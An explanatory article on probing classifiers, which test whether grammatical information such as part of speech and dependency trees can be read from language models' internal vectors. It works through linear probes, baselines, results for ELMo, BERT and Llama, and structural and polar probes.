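# Probing a neural network's internal representations for syntax and word similarity

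## What is a probe, and what question does it answer?

A neural network that processes language turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes further vectors from those. Language models, the most common kind of such network today, learn by predicting words in text that has no grammatical labels. Probing tests whether information about grammar and word meaning can still be recovered from the vectors. A researcher runs annotated text through the trained network, records the vectors, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the annotations from them. This smaller model is called a probe, or sometimes a probing classifier or diagnostic classifier.

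### From words to vectors

Most current language models use a design called the transformer. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how such models typically learn. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word. Its predictions start out no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce that error.

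The model passes text through a series of layers to make a prediction. It first looks up a starting vector for each word in a table. Strictly, it looks up a vector for each word piece, since GPT-3, a large model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each layer then replaces every word's vector with a new one, mainly through self-attention, which assigns a weight to each preceding word (in some models, to the following words too) and blends their vectors in those proportions. After one layer, the vector for "bank" can already carry some information about a "river" a few words back. GPT-3 has 96 such layers. A word's vector at a given layer is called its representation, or hidden state, at that layer.

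Older systems only looked up a stored vector for each word. Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), two widely used methods, learn this static vector from the words that appear near the word in text, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. A word like "play" has several senses but only one vector. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) lists the words nearest to "play" among GloVe's vectors, and they include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer", but nothing related to the theatre. The paper also introduced ELMo, a network that computes a separate, contextual vector for each occurrence of a word. For "play" in a sentence about a baseball fielder, the occurrence with the nearest vector came from another sentence about sport. For "play" in a sentence about a Broadway play, it came from a sentence about actors and their roles. Both uses are nouns, so the contextual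 vectors separated two senses that part of speech could not distinguish.

Linguists distinguish a word type, which is a word as a dictionary item, from a word token, which is one occurrence of that word in a text. Static vectors represent types, and contextual vectors represent tokens. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), an introduction to the subject, argues that finding one vector per type was a harder problem than anyone needed to solve, because that vector had to cover all of a word's meanings.

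### What the probe has to predict

A word's part of speech is its grammatical class in a particular sentence. In "The dog chased a cat," the words are, in order, a determiner, noun, verb, determiner, and noun. The same word can have a different class in another sentence, as "dog" does in "Troubles dog him," where it is a verb.

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to its head, the word it depends on. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" depends on "chased" as its subject and "cat" depends on it as its object. "The" depends on "dog", "a" depends on "cat", and "chased" is the root, which has no head. "Dog" and "cat" are three places apart in the sentence but only two links apart in the tree. Trees are interesting to look for because their structure can differ from word order in this way.

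A similarity judgment is a number that people give to a pair of words, on a scale from unrelated to nearly the same. Most people would rate "dog" and "cat" well above "dog" and "table". In a network, researchers usually measure similarity with the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors. This cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can compare it with human ratings without any further training.

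Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, care about grammar because linguists largely agree on the correct labels, so researchers can check a method's results against them. They also use probes where no agreed labels exist, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses using probes in filters meant to detect deceptive intent.

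### The procedure

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, sets out its parts in a compact notation. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and somebody has trained it on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. For a language model, $x$ is a stretch of text and $\hat{y}$ a prediction of the next word. On the way to its output the model computes $f_l(x)$, the representation of $x$ at layer $l$. The probe is a function

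$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

from that representation to a property $z$, such as the part of speech. Training and testing it takes a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$, a collection of inputs with the correct property written beside each. The result is a score, $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, most often accuracy. All four arguments matter. A different form of probe or a different set of annotated sentences can move the score while the network stays exactly as it was.

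The simplest common choice for $g$ is a linear probe. Writing $h$ for the vector $f_l(x)$, it computes

$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one class. For each class, the probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ and adds a constant from $b$. The softmax function then turns the results into probabilities. With 17 parts of speech and vectors of 768 numbers, the probe has about 13,000 parameters, which training adjusts to raise the probability of the correct labels. The training problem for a linear probe like this is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

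The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. If they could change too, training would add part-of-speech information to the vectors, and a high score would reflect that training rather than what the network had already learned. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points of a system. A thermometer can have adjustable parts as long as it doesn't change the temperature. They stop the probe's error signal from reaching the model.

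Researchers test the probe on examples that were not in its training data, because a model with enough parameters can memorize its training labels, even random ones. Using new sentences only partly guards against this, because most of their words also appear in the training data. If "dog" was labeled as a noun a hundred times in training, the probe may simply have learned that "dog" is a noun.

A probe's score also needs to be compared with other scores. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015) uses a lower baseline and an approximate upper bound. The baseline is the score from always guessing the most common class. The upper bound is the score from giving each word its own most frequent class. No classifier could do better with static vectors, because each word has only one vector. For example, "put" can be present or past tense, but the classifier always gives it the same label.

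### Where the method came from

Belinkov traces the method to two studies from 2015, both on static vectors. In the first, Köhn wanted to know what word vectors contain. Measuring how much they improve a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, had given little insight into this. Köhn therefore trained linear classifiers in seven languages to predict features of a word from its vector alone, with no context. These features included the word's part of speech, the part of speech of its head, its case and its tense. Part-of-speech accuracy reached 94.4% with vectors from skip-gram, a variety of word2vec. Köhn also proved that such a classifier divides the vector space into one convex region per class, so a high score means that nouns, for example, lie together in a single region with few verbs. In the second study, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda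 and colleagues (2015) predicted facts rather than grammar. They used the word2vec vectors of countries and cities to predict entries in a public database, such as latitude or income per head. On countries and cities that did not occur in the training data, the predictions had about 30% less error than a simple baseline.

The following year, Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to a whole translation network, classifying its internal states by grammatical properties. Older translation systems had grammar built in, but this one had learned only from example translations, and they wanted to know what syntax it had picked up and how much. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained classifiers on Wikipedia sentences to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from a vector representing the entire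 sentence. Alain and Bengio, working on image recognition, had the same idea at about the same time and introduced the word "probe" for a linear classifier of this kind.

### Decodable, represented, used

A good score is direct evidence only that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can recover it from the representation, on unseen examples, better than the baseline does. Many studies have gone further and claimed that the network represents the property or uses it. Belinkov complains that the literature is full of undefined terms such as "quality", "readability" and "usability".

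Decodability has more to do with convenience than with presence. The grammar of a sentence is already implicit in its text, and no amount of computation on the text can add information about it. In the terms of information theory, where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells about another,

$$I(z; f_l(x)) \le I(z; x).$$

Yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes are more accurate on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they probed. The later layers held no more information about the picture, but they arranged it in a form that a linear probe could use more easily. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of its raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone in the savannah. Calling information "decodable" therefore means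 little without specifying the kind of probe. For language models, the inequality applies to a layer as a whole. The vector of one word can gain information from layer to layer, because attention brings it in from the neighbouring words.

Saying that a network represents a property means that training has put the property itself into the vectors, not just information from which a probe can work it out. Several early results show the difference. Gupta and colleagues predicted countries' telephone calling codes well, with a typical error of 12% of the length of the ranked list, against 27% for the baseline. But calling codes follow geography. Those beginning with 2 are mostly African and those beginning with 4 belong to western and northern Europe, so a vector that reflects a country's location is enough to predict its code well. The same method did worse than the baseline on the numeric codes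 that the standards body ISO assigns in roughly alphabetical order.

Sentence length is an even clearer example. One of the sentence vectors that Adi and colleagues tested was a plain average of word vectors, which nobody designed to record length. A classifier sorted these averages into eight length classes with 45% to 65% accuracy, where guessing the most common class gives 20%. Replacing every word with a random one hardly lowered the score, so the choice of words did not explain the result. Word vectors scatter roughly around zero and cancel more as more of them are averaged, so longer sentences get shorter vectors. The probe can therefore detect length, but only as a side effect of averaging. Some gains of this sort do not even require training. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw a probe's error drop from 8% to 2% after the data had passed through layers with random weights.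 A probe may also have learned the property from its own labels, which requires separate controls to check.

Whether the network uses the property depends on what happens in the later layers and the output. A representation can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which an earlier stage produced and later layers never use. A probe cannot distinguish this from information the network does use, because it reads the representation without taking part in the prediction. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that networks use the properties probes find. A linear probe's simplicity alone does not guarantee that it finds only features the network relies on, though some researchers argued that it would. Testing for use requires changing the representation and seeing whether the output changes.

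If later layers depend on a property, it can be extracted from the representation, because those layers extract it. But they are not linear, so a linear probe may miss what they find. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from the representation, the property is not there, or at least not in a useful form. Barez and colleagues list concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent as one of the misuses of probing. Their position is safer when researchers have tried only one kind of probe. A failed linear probe is evidence against a linear encoding, but the network may encode the property in another form.

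## Can parts of speech be read from a network's internal states?

English parts of speech can largely be read from a network's internal states. In 2019, a linear probe on ELMo's internal states identified the right part of speech for about 97% of words in newspaper text, almost as many as the best program built for that purpose. This is less striking than it looks, because giving each word its most common tag, regardless of the sentence, already gets about 92% right.

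### Building the probe

A part-of-speech probe needs text in which people have tagged every word. For English, this has often been the *Wall Street Journal* portion of the Penn Treebank. Its 45 tags are finer than the classes taught in school. For example, "eat", "eats", "ate" and "eaten" each have a different tag. Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme designed to work across languages, has only 17 tags. Manning's *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* gives the usual split of the *Journal* text as 912,344 words for training, 131,768 for choosing settings and 129,654 for the final test, counting punctuation marks as words.

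The researcher runs each sentence through the frozen network and stores one vector per word from the chosen layer. If the network splits a word into pieces, the researcher needs a rule for choosing one piece's vector. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, took the last piece. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, took the first, reasoning that averaging over the pieces might dilute the information about word class. The rule can matter a good deal. If a strictly left-to-right network splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", it computes the vector for "ling" without any information from the later pieces.

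The probe then computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ from the word's vector $h$. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, that the only tags were noun, verb and determiner, and that partway through training the probe's weights were

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the network's vector for "book" in "hand me that book" be $h = (1, 0.5)$. The noun row gives a score of $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1.5$. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which is 5.85 here.

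| Tag | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.77 |
| Verb | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Determiner | −1 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

The probe predicts "noun". For "book" in "book that flight", the network computes a different vector, say $(0.2, 1)$. The scores become −0.6, 1.8 and −0.7, so the probe assigns "verb" a probability of 0.85. If "book" had a static vector, the probe would have to give the same answer both times.

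Training lowers the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\left(z^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}\right).$$

For "book" as a noun, this loss is $-\log 0.77 = 0.27$. If the correct tag had been the determiner, it would have been 2.8. Each training step adds a multiple of $h$ to the correct tag's row, in proportion to 1 minus that tag's probability. It also subtracts a multiple of $h$ from every other row, in proportion to the probability of that row's tag. The constants in $b$ change the same way. One step of size 1 on this example would raise the noun's probability from 0.77 to 0.88. Real training takes much smaller steps over many words. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes through the data, stopping early if the probe was no longer improving. Some researchers also penalize large weights, as in *Implicit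 Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026).

Accuracy is the share of test words whose most probable tag matches the annotators' tag. On a test set the size of the Treebank's, one percentage point is about 1,300 words.

### What an accuracy should be compared with

Köhn's two reference points apply here too. One always guesses the most common tag overall, and the other, which is much stronger, uses a lookup table to guess each word's own most common tag. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, report that the lookup table is about 92% accurate on the *Wall Street Journal* text, even though 55% of the words there, counting repeats, can take more than one tag. "Back" can take six, including adjective ("a back seat"), noun ("in the back"), verb ("back the bill") and adverb ("twenty-one back then"). The table does well because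 most ambiguous words have one tag that is much more common than their others. "A", for example, can be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner.

Static vectors show how well a probe can tag a word without its context. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on GloVe vectors and got 90.49% accuracy on the Treebank. This is slightly below the accuracy of the lookup table, which Köhn used as the approximate upper bound for static vectors.

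Taggers, programs trained specifically to assign these tags, are at the other end of the scale. The best one that did not use a pretrained contextual network had reached 97.96% accuracy. Jurafsky and Martin put human accuracy at about 97% too, but Manning doubts that figure. In an early experiment for the Treebank, two annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when they tagged text from scratch and on 4.1% when they only corrected a program's output. Part of that drop presumably came from both annotators accepting the same tags from the program.

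Manning also examined 100 errors made by a tagger with about 97.3% accuracy. In 15.5% of them the Treebank's tag was wrong, and in another 28% the annotators had been inconsistent or had no rule to follow. The Treebank tags expressions like "the '30s" as numbers about as often as plural nouns. These flaws in the corpus account at least partly for errors on more than 1% of all words in the text. Differences of a few tenths of a point near the top of the scale are therefore weak evidence about grammar. Accuracy per word is also a generous measure, because it includes easy tokens such as commas. Taggers at this level get every word right in only 55–57% of sentences.

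### Seventeen tasks, six networks

The 90.49% for GloVe comes from the first experiment in Liu and colleagues' paper, the broadest test of its kind at the time. They tested six networks: three versions of ELMo, two sizes of BERT (a transformer that uses the words on both sides of each word) and OpenAI's first transformer language model, which uses only the preceding words. They trained a separate linear probe on every layer of each network for each of seventeen tasks. In some tasks, the probe labeled each word, for example with its part of speech. In others, it marked stretches of text, such as names, or decided from two words' vectors whether and how the words were related.

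On Treebank tags, the best layers of the two LSTM-based versions of ELMo scored 97.26% and 97.31%, within one percentage point of the best tagger. The table shows results for five of the tasks, each scored out of 100 on its own measure. The ELMo column is for the original version, and both network columns show the best layer's score.

| Task | GloVe | ELMo | BERT (large) | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
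| Part of speech | 90.49 | 97.26 | 96.73 | 97.96 |
| Supertag | 71.58 | 93.31 | 94.28 | 94.70 |
| Role of a preposition | 40.79 | 75.44 | 79.17 | 66.89 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 53.22 | 82.85 | 84.44 | 91.38 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.94 | 29.37 | 46.46 | 39.83 |

A supertag is a very detailed part of speech that also specifies what the word combines with. A preposition's role is the meaning it expresses in its sentence, such as place in "at this hotel" or time in "in October". Contextual vectors beat GloVe on every task, and by much larger margins on supertags and preposition roles than on ordinary parts of speech. This makes sense because the lookup table leaves only about eight points to gain on parts of speech, while a preposition like "in" often changes its role from one sentence to another.

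Moving from GloVe to ELMo removed about 70% of the probe's errors on parts of speech. Part of that gain doesn't depend on context. ELMo's lowest layer computes each word's vector from its letters alone, and a probe on that layer scored 93.31%. Spelling helps with words that were absent from the probe's training data, which make up nearly 3% of the Treebank's test words and have no entry in a lookup table. The next layer up, the first to use the surrounding words, added the remaining four points. Those words can distinguish the verb "back" in "back the bill" from the noun in "in the back", and the determiner "that" in "does that flight serve dinner" from the conjunction in "I thought that your flight was earlier". Some ambiguities can't be resolved from the rest of the sentence. In one of Manning's examples, "They set up absurd situations", only the preceding sentences show whether "set" is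 present or past.

OpenAI's model scored 93.82% on the Treebank, the lowest of the six. It was the only one that used just the preceding words, so it had no context for the verb "book" in "book that flight". Its training text was also all in lower case, so it could not use capital letters to recognise names.

### Where the linear probes failed

The linear probes did badly on several tasks, including conjunct identification, which means marking the parts that a word like "and" joins. In "She bought fresh bread and a bottle of milk", these are "fresh bread" and "a bottle of milk". The probe has to classify each word as inside or outside these parts using only that word's vector. On ELMo's best layer, it scored 38.72.

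Liu and colleagues tried two stronger probes of nearly equal size to find out whether the information was missing or a linear probe just couldn't extract it. One was a multilayer perceptron, which puts a hidden layer of 1,024 units between the vector and the answer but still works on one word at a time. The other put an LSTM in front of the linear probe. An LSTM is a recurrent network, the kind ELMo is built from, that processes a sentence word by word and carries information forward. The researchers trained the LSTM together with the linear probe and kept ELMo frozen.

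For spotting grammatical errors, the score rose from 29.37 with the linear probe to 47.45 with the perceptron and 48.90 with the LSTM. The vectors contained useful information that the linear probe was too weak to extract. The LSTM had a larger advantage over the perceptron when the task was to label the phrase three levels above a word in a tree of nested phrases. There the linear probe scored 67.50, the perceptron 78.80 and the LSTM 84.96. On conjuncts, the perceptron scored 55.09, while a much larger probe, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM followed by a perceptron, scored 87.07.

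Liu and colleagues concluded that ELMo had not captured the information these two tasks need, because a probe improved more when it could learn to combine words than when it only had extra parameters. This is good evidence that much of the information is missing from the single word's vector, though they tried only one size of perceptron. It is weaker evidence about the network as a whole, because the LSTM probe could also use the vectors of other words in the sentence, and the answer may have been spread over several of them. The LSTM probe may equally have learned to compute the phrase structure itself, in which case its high score reflects its own ability more than the information in ELMo.

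### Larger and newer models

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 probing studies and found that part of speech was the most frequently probed property, but researchers had tested it on only 23% of the language models in those studies and had hardly looked at the larger recent ones. To fill this gap, they built a benchmark, also called *Holmes*, that trains linear probes on a model's last layer for 208 English datasets covering word structure, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse. Across 59 models, the probes did clearly better on word structure and syntax than on the other three. Waldis and colleagues suggest this is because a word's grammatical class depends mostly on its neighbours, whereas the rhetorical relation between two passages can depend on text that is far apart.

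They rank models by mean winning rate, which is how often a model scores higher than the others on the same data. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the rate was 52% for encoders, which use the words on both sides like BERT, and 21% for decoders, which use only the preceding words as most chat models do. A much larger decoder, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, still did worse than BERT on parts of speech. Its vectors gave lower and less steady accuracy for the twenty most common words in the tagging datasets. The likely reason, which also handicapped OpenAI's early model, is that a decoder can't use the words that follow. Its vector for "the" has no context to draw on at the start of a sentence but plenty in the middle, so the same word ends up with very different vectors.

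Using only the last layer could distort this comparison, because a transformer's last layer is often not its best for grammar. In the 2019 experiment, tagging accuracy fell four points between the best layer and the last in the larger BERT, an encoder, and less than two points in OpenAI's decoder, so the last layer did not favour the encoder, at least in those two models.

Within a family of models, size affects scores. In the Pythia models, which are decoders, scores on word structure and syntax jumped once the models passed about half a billion parameters, then grew slowly. In the T5 models, which combine an encoder with a decoder, the jump came at about one billion parameters.

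Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the winning rate by an average of 10% on word structure and 5% on syntax, but lowered it by an average of 3% on meaning. The change on word structure ranged from a loss of 8% for the smallest Llama-2 chat model to a gain of 41% for FLAN-UL2, so the average poorly predicts the effect on any particular model. Further training can also bring gains without instructions. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) continued training Llama-3-8B on ordinary text, and part-of-speech accuracy at the last layer rose by about 1.5 points.

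Bondielli and colleagues studied the same decoder, Llama-3, in more detail. Using the 17 Universal Dependencies tags and English text from many genres, they trained a linear probe that scored 88% on the starting vectors and 92% near the top of the network. The corpus and tags differ from the Treebank's, so the 92% does not mean that Llama-3 encodes parts of speech less well than ELMo did. The four-point gain from context is a more useful comparison, and it is of the same order as ELMo's.

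They also tested whether the vectors represent each part of speech separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, hoping that each number would stand for one recognisable thing. No single number corresponded to a part of speech, but groups of numbers did. Using only 498 of the roughly 130,000 numbers, a classifier tagged new text with 89% accuracy. Replacing half of the 498 with random others cut this to 69%. The groups overlapped, mostly between related classes. For example, some numbers that marked verbs were also nonzero for nouns with the same form, such as "drink". Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, had likewise found that language models encode related parts of speech jointly, and that the pattern was the same across languages.

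Determiners and other classes with few members needed only small groups. Bondielli and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of a cleaner grammatical category. A network can represent a handful of fixed words with one number for each, without any general notion of a determiner.

### African languages

Almost all of this evidence is about English. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) tested seven models on Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija, the English-based creole of Nigeria. Their probe was a small perceptron with 50 hidden units that used the first piece of each word. They caution that another rule might give different results, especially in languages whose words break into many pieces. They report selectivity rather than raw accuracy. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy that the same probe reaches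 when every word type has a random tag.

In five of the six languages, selectivity was clearly positive for every model, and it was higher in models trained on more text in the language. The large version of XLM-R, which was trained on 100 languages, only eight of them African, scored 20.0 points on Luganda. After further training on 17 African languages, it scored 27.0. Luganda was not one of the 17, so the gain must have come from training on other languages, and Aduah and Meyer point to the Bantu languages among them, which are related to Luganda. AfroLM, which was trained on Luganda itself, scored only slightly higher, at 28.0.

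Igbo was the exception, with no model scoring above 7.6. AfriBERTa scored −0.8, meaning that its probe learned random tags slightly better than real ones. Aduah and Meyer attribute this to the small share of Igbo's language family, Volta-Niger, in the models' training data. That may be part of the reason, but AfriBERTa had trained on Igbo, and so had AfroLM, which scored 3.4. Low selectivity can also mean that the random tags were easy to memorise. If Igbo text repeats a small set of words more than text in the other languages does, more would be subtracted from its score even if the models encoded its grammar equally well.

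## Is the whole parse tree of a sentence represented?

A simple probe can recover most, but not all, of a sentence's dependency tree from a network's internal states. The best-known evidence comes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019). The probe only measures distances between word vectors. On newspaper text, it recovered about 82% of the tree's links from BERT's vectors, compared with 49% for a baseline that links each word to the next.

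A part of speech belongs to a single word, but a parse tree relates all the words of a sentence to each other. Predicting words might teach a network something about trees, because good predictions can depend on how words are related. The Stanford NLP Group's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. Predicting well how the story continues therefore depends on linking "was" to "chef", six words back, rather than to "store".

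### Turning a tree into distances

The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chase small cats", "chase" is the root, "dogs" and "cats" depend on it, and "small" depends on "cats". The path from "dogs" to "small" runs through "chase" and "cats", so they are three links apart. The distances between all pairs of words determine the whole tree except the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. Hewitt and Manning could therefore ask whether distances between a network's word vectors match distances in the tree.

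Word vectors also contain a lot of information that has nothing to do with syntax, so the probe first multiplies each vector $h$ by a matrix $B$. This gives a new list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The probe's distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between their new lists. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence.

Suppose that $B$ places "chase" at $(0,0,0)$, "dogs" at $(1,0,0)$, "cats" at $(0,1,0)$ and "small" at $(0,1,1)$.

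| Pair | Links apart | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cats, small | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| chase, small | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1.73 |

The squared distance between two words equals their distance in the tree. Each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is the number of links between the words. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that this construction works for any tree, using one dimension fewer than there are words.

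Plain distances would not work for most trees. They would work for this one because its links form a chain from "dogs" to "small", so the four words could be placed on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3. They fail when a word has three links, as "chase" does in "dogs often chase small cats". "Dogs" and "often" would each have to be 1 away from "chase" and 2 away from each other, which puts "chase" exactly halfway between them. "Chase" would also have to be halfway between "dogs" and "cats". "Often" and "cats" would then be at the same point, although they are two links apart. With squared distances, "often" can be placed one step from "chase" in a fourth direction.

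Hewitt and Manning had found that squaring the distance worked better in practice but hadn't explained why. Coenen and colleagues also noted that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. A network could thus come close to the ideal arrangement by putting each word a random step away from its head, without coordinating the steps across the sentence. They didn't show that BERT does this. In BERT, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on its grammatical type, so the real arrangement departs systematically from the ideal.

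### Training and scoring the probe

The network stays frozen, and training adjusts only $B$, to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \right|.$$

Here $d_T$ is the tree distance according to the annotators, $\ell$ runs over the training sentences and $|s_\ell|$ is the number of words in a sentence. Doubling a sentence's length roughly quadruples its number of word pairs, so dividing by the squared length keeps long sentences from dominating.

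On a new sentence the predicted distances are rarely whole numbers, so they don't directly give a tree. The researchers build one by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and add each link unless its two words are already connected. Suppose a probe predicts 0.9 for "dogs" and "chase", 1.0 for "small" and "cats", 1.3 for "chase" and "small", 1.5 for "chase" and "cats", and more for the other pairs. The first three links connect all four words, so the procedure stops there, with "chase" linked to "small" instead of to "cats".

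The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of the true links that this tree contains, ignoring which word is the head and what type of link it is. The faulty tree above gets two of three links right, or 67%. That tree links every word to its neighbour, so a network that recorded only word positions could also score 67% on this sentence. Any UUAS therefore has to be compared with the score from linking neighbours on the same text. Hewitt and Manning also reported the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which includes pairs of words that have no direct link.

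A second probe, with its own matrix $B$, uses the squared length $\|Bh\|^2$ to predict a word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. In the worked example, the same points happen to give the right depths as well as the right distances, with squared lengths of 0 for "chase", 1 for "dogs" and "cats" and 2 for "small". Distances don't give the direction of a link, but depths do, because the deeper of two linked words is the one that depends on the other.

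### ELMo and BERT against their baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained both probes on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, converted into dependency trees. The table gives the main results. The scores for the links and the root exclude punctuation.

| Vectors | Links recovered (UUAS) | Distance correlation | Root found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
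| ELMo's lowest layer, no context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| Weighted average of those vectors, nearer words counting more | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Those vectors passed through an LSTM layer with random weights | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first context layer | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT (base), layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT (large), layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

The LSTM with random weights is the most informative baseline. It mixes information between words just as ELMo's own layer does, but it has learned nothing, so the 17 points between it and ELMo are a fair measure of what ELMo's training added. The random LSTM's trees were mostly the neighbour-linking tree with a few simple deviations. The comparison gives no equivalent measure for BERT, which has a different design and was not tested with random weights. The poor results for vectors without context are reassuring,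 because the probe evidently can't work out trees from the identity of the words alone.

The trees were also encoded in relatively few dimensions. The vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but letting $B$ produce more than 64 or 128 did not improve the results for any of the three networks.

Hewitt and Manning concluded that entire syntax trees are embedded in the geometry of these networks. This is reasonable as a claim about the probe's target, which covers the distance between every pair of words, but too strong as a description of its output. At a UUAS of 82.5%, more than one link in six is wrong. If errors were independent, the probe would get all 19 links in a 20-word sentence right about 3% of the time. Errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, which would raise that figure, but UUAS measures the share of correct links and gives little indication of how many whole trees are correct.

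### Adding direction and type

Distances alone can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". The depth probe can't either, because both nouns are one link below the verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Polar Probe, which also uses the direction of the step from one word to another. In the worked example, the step from "chase" to its subject runs along the first axis, the step to its object along the second, and the step from "cats" to its adjective along the third. If subjects lay in the same direction from their verbs in every sentence, that direction would identify them.

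The Polar Probe is still a single matrix, but its training loss has a second term. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two links, each written as the difference between the vectors of the linked words. For every such pair of links, training reduces

$$\left(\cos(Bs, Bs') - m\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they don't. This pushes links of the same type to be parallel and links of different types to be perpendicular. To classify a new link, the probe finds the type whose average direction lies closest to the same line. Whether the link points along that direction or against it shows which word is the head.

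The two parts of the loss sometimes conflict. In "small old cats", both adjectives should be one step from "cats" in the same direction, which would put them at the same point, but they are two links apart in the tree. In practice the conflict did little harm, and the Polar Probe recovered about as many links as the structural probe.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the Polar Probe on English web text, using layer 16 of BERT (large) and of two decoders with seven billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral. One score measures how well the angles between links separate pairs of the same type from pairs of different types, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The Polar Probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. The Polar Probe scored only 50% on a network with random weights, so the probe couldn't have created the pattern by itself.

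The network's original vectors reached 80% without a probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues think this is because words with the same part of speech lie close together, so the direction from a noun to its determiner, for example, is much the same in every sentence. If so, some of the apparent knowledge of relations is word-class information that simpler probes already find.

A stricter measure is the labeled attachment score, the share of links for which both the head and the type are right. It was 70.2% for BERT and 60.6% and 62.9% for the two decoders. These networks therefore represent much of the labeled, directed tree in linear form, but in the decoders more than a third of the links had the wrong head, the wrong type, or both.

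### The same probe with a parser's loss

Researchers were training parsers long before the structural probe, usually with a different method. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probe's training method had any advantage. They kept the matrix $B$ and its size and changed only the loss. Their loss is the total predicted distance along the true tree's links minus the total for the current minimum spanning tree. It is zero when the two trees match and positive when another tree is shorter. Such a probe only has to place linked words near each other and other words further away, without predicting whether two words are four links apart or five.

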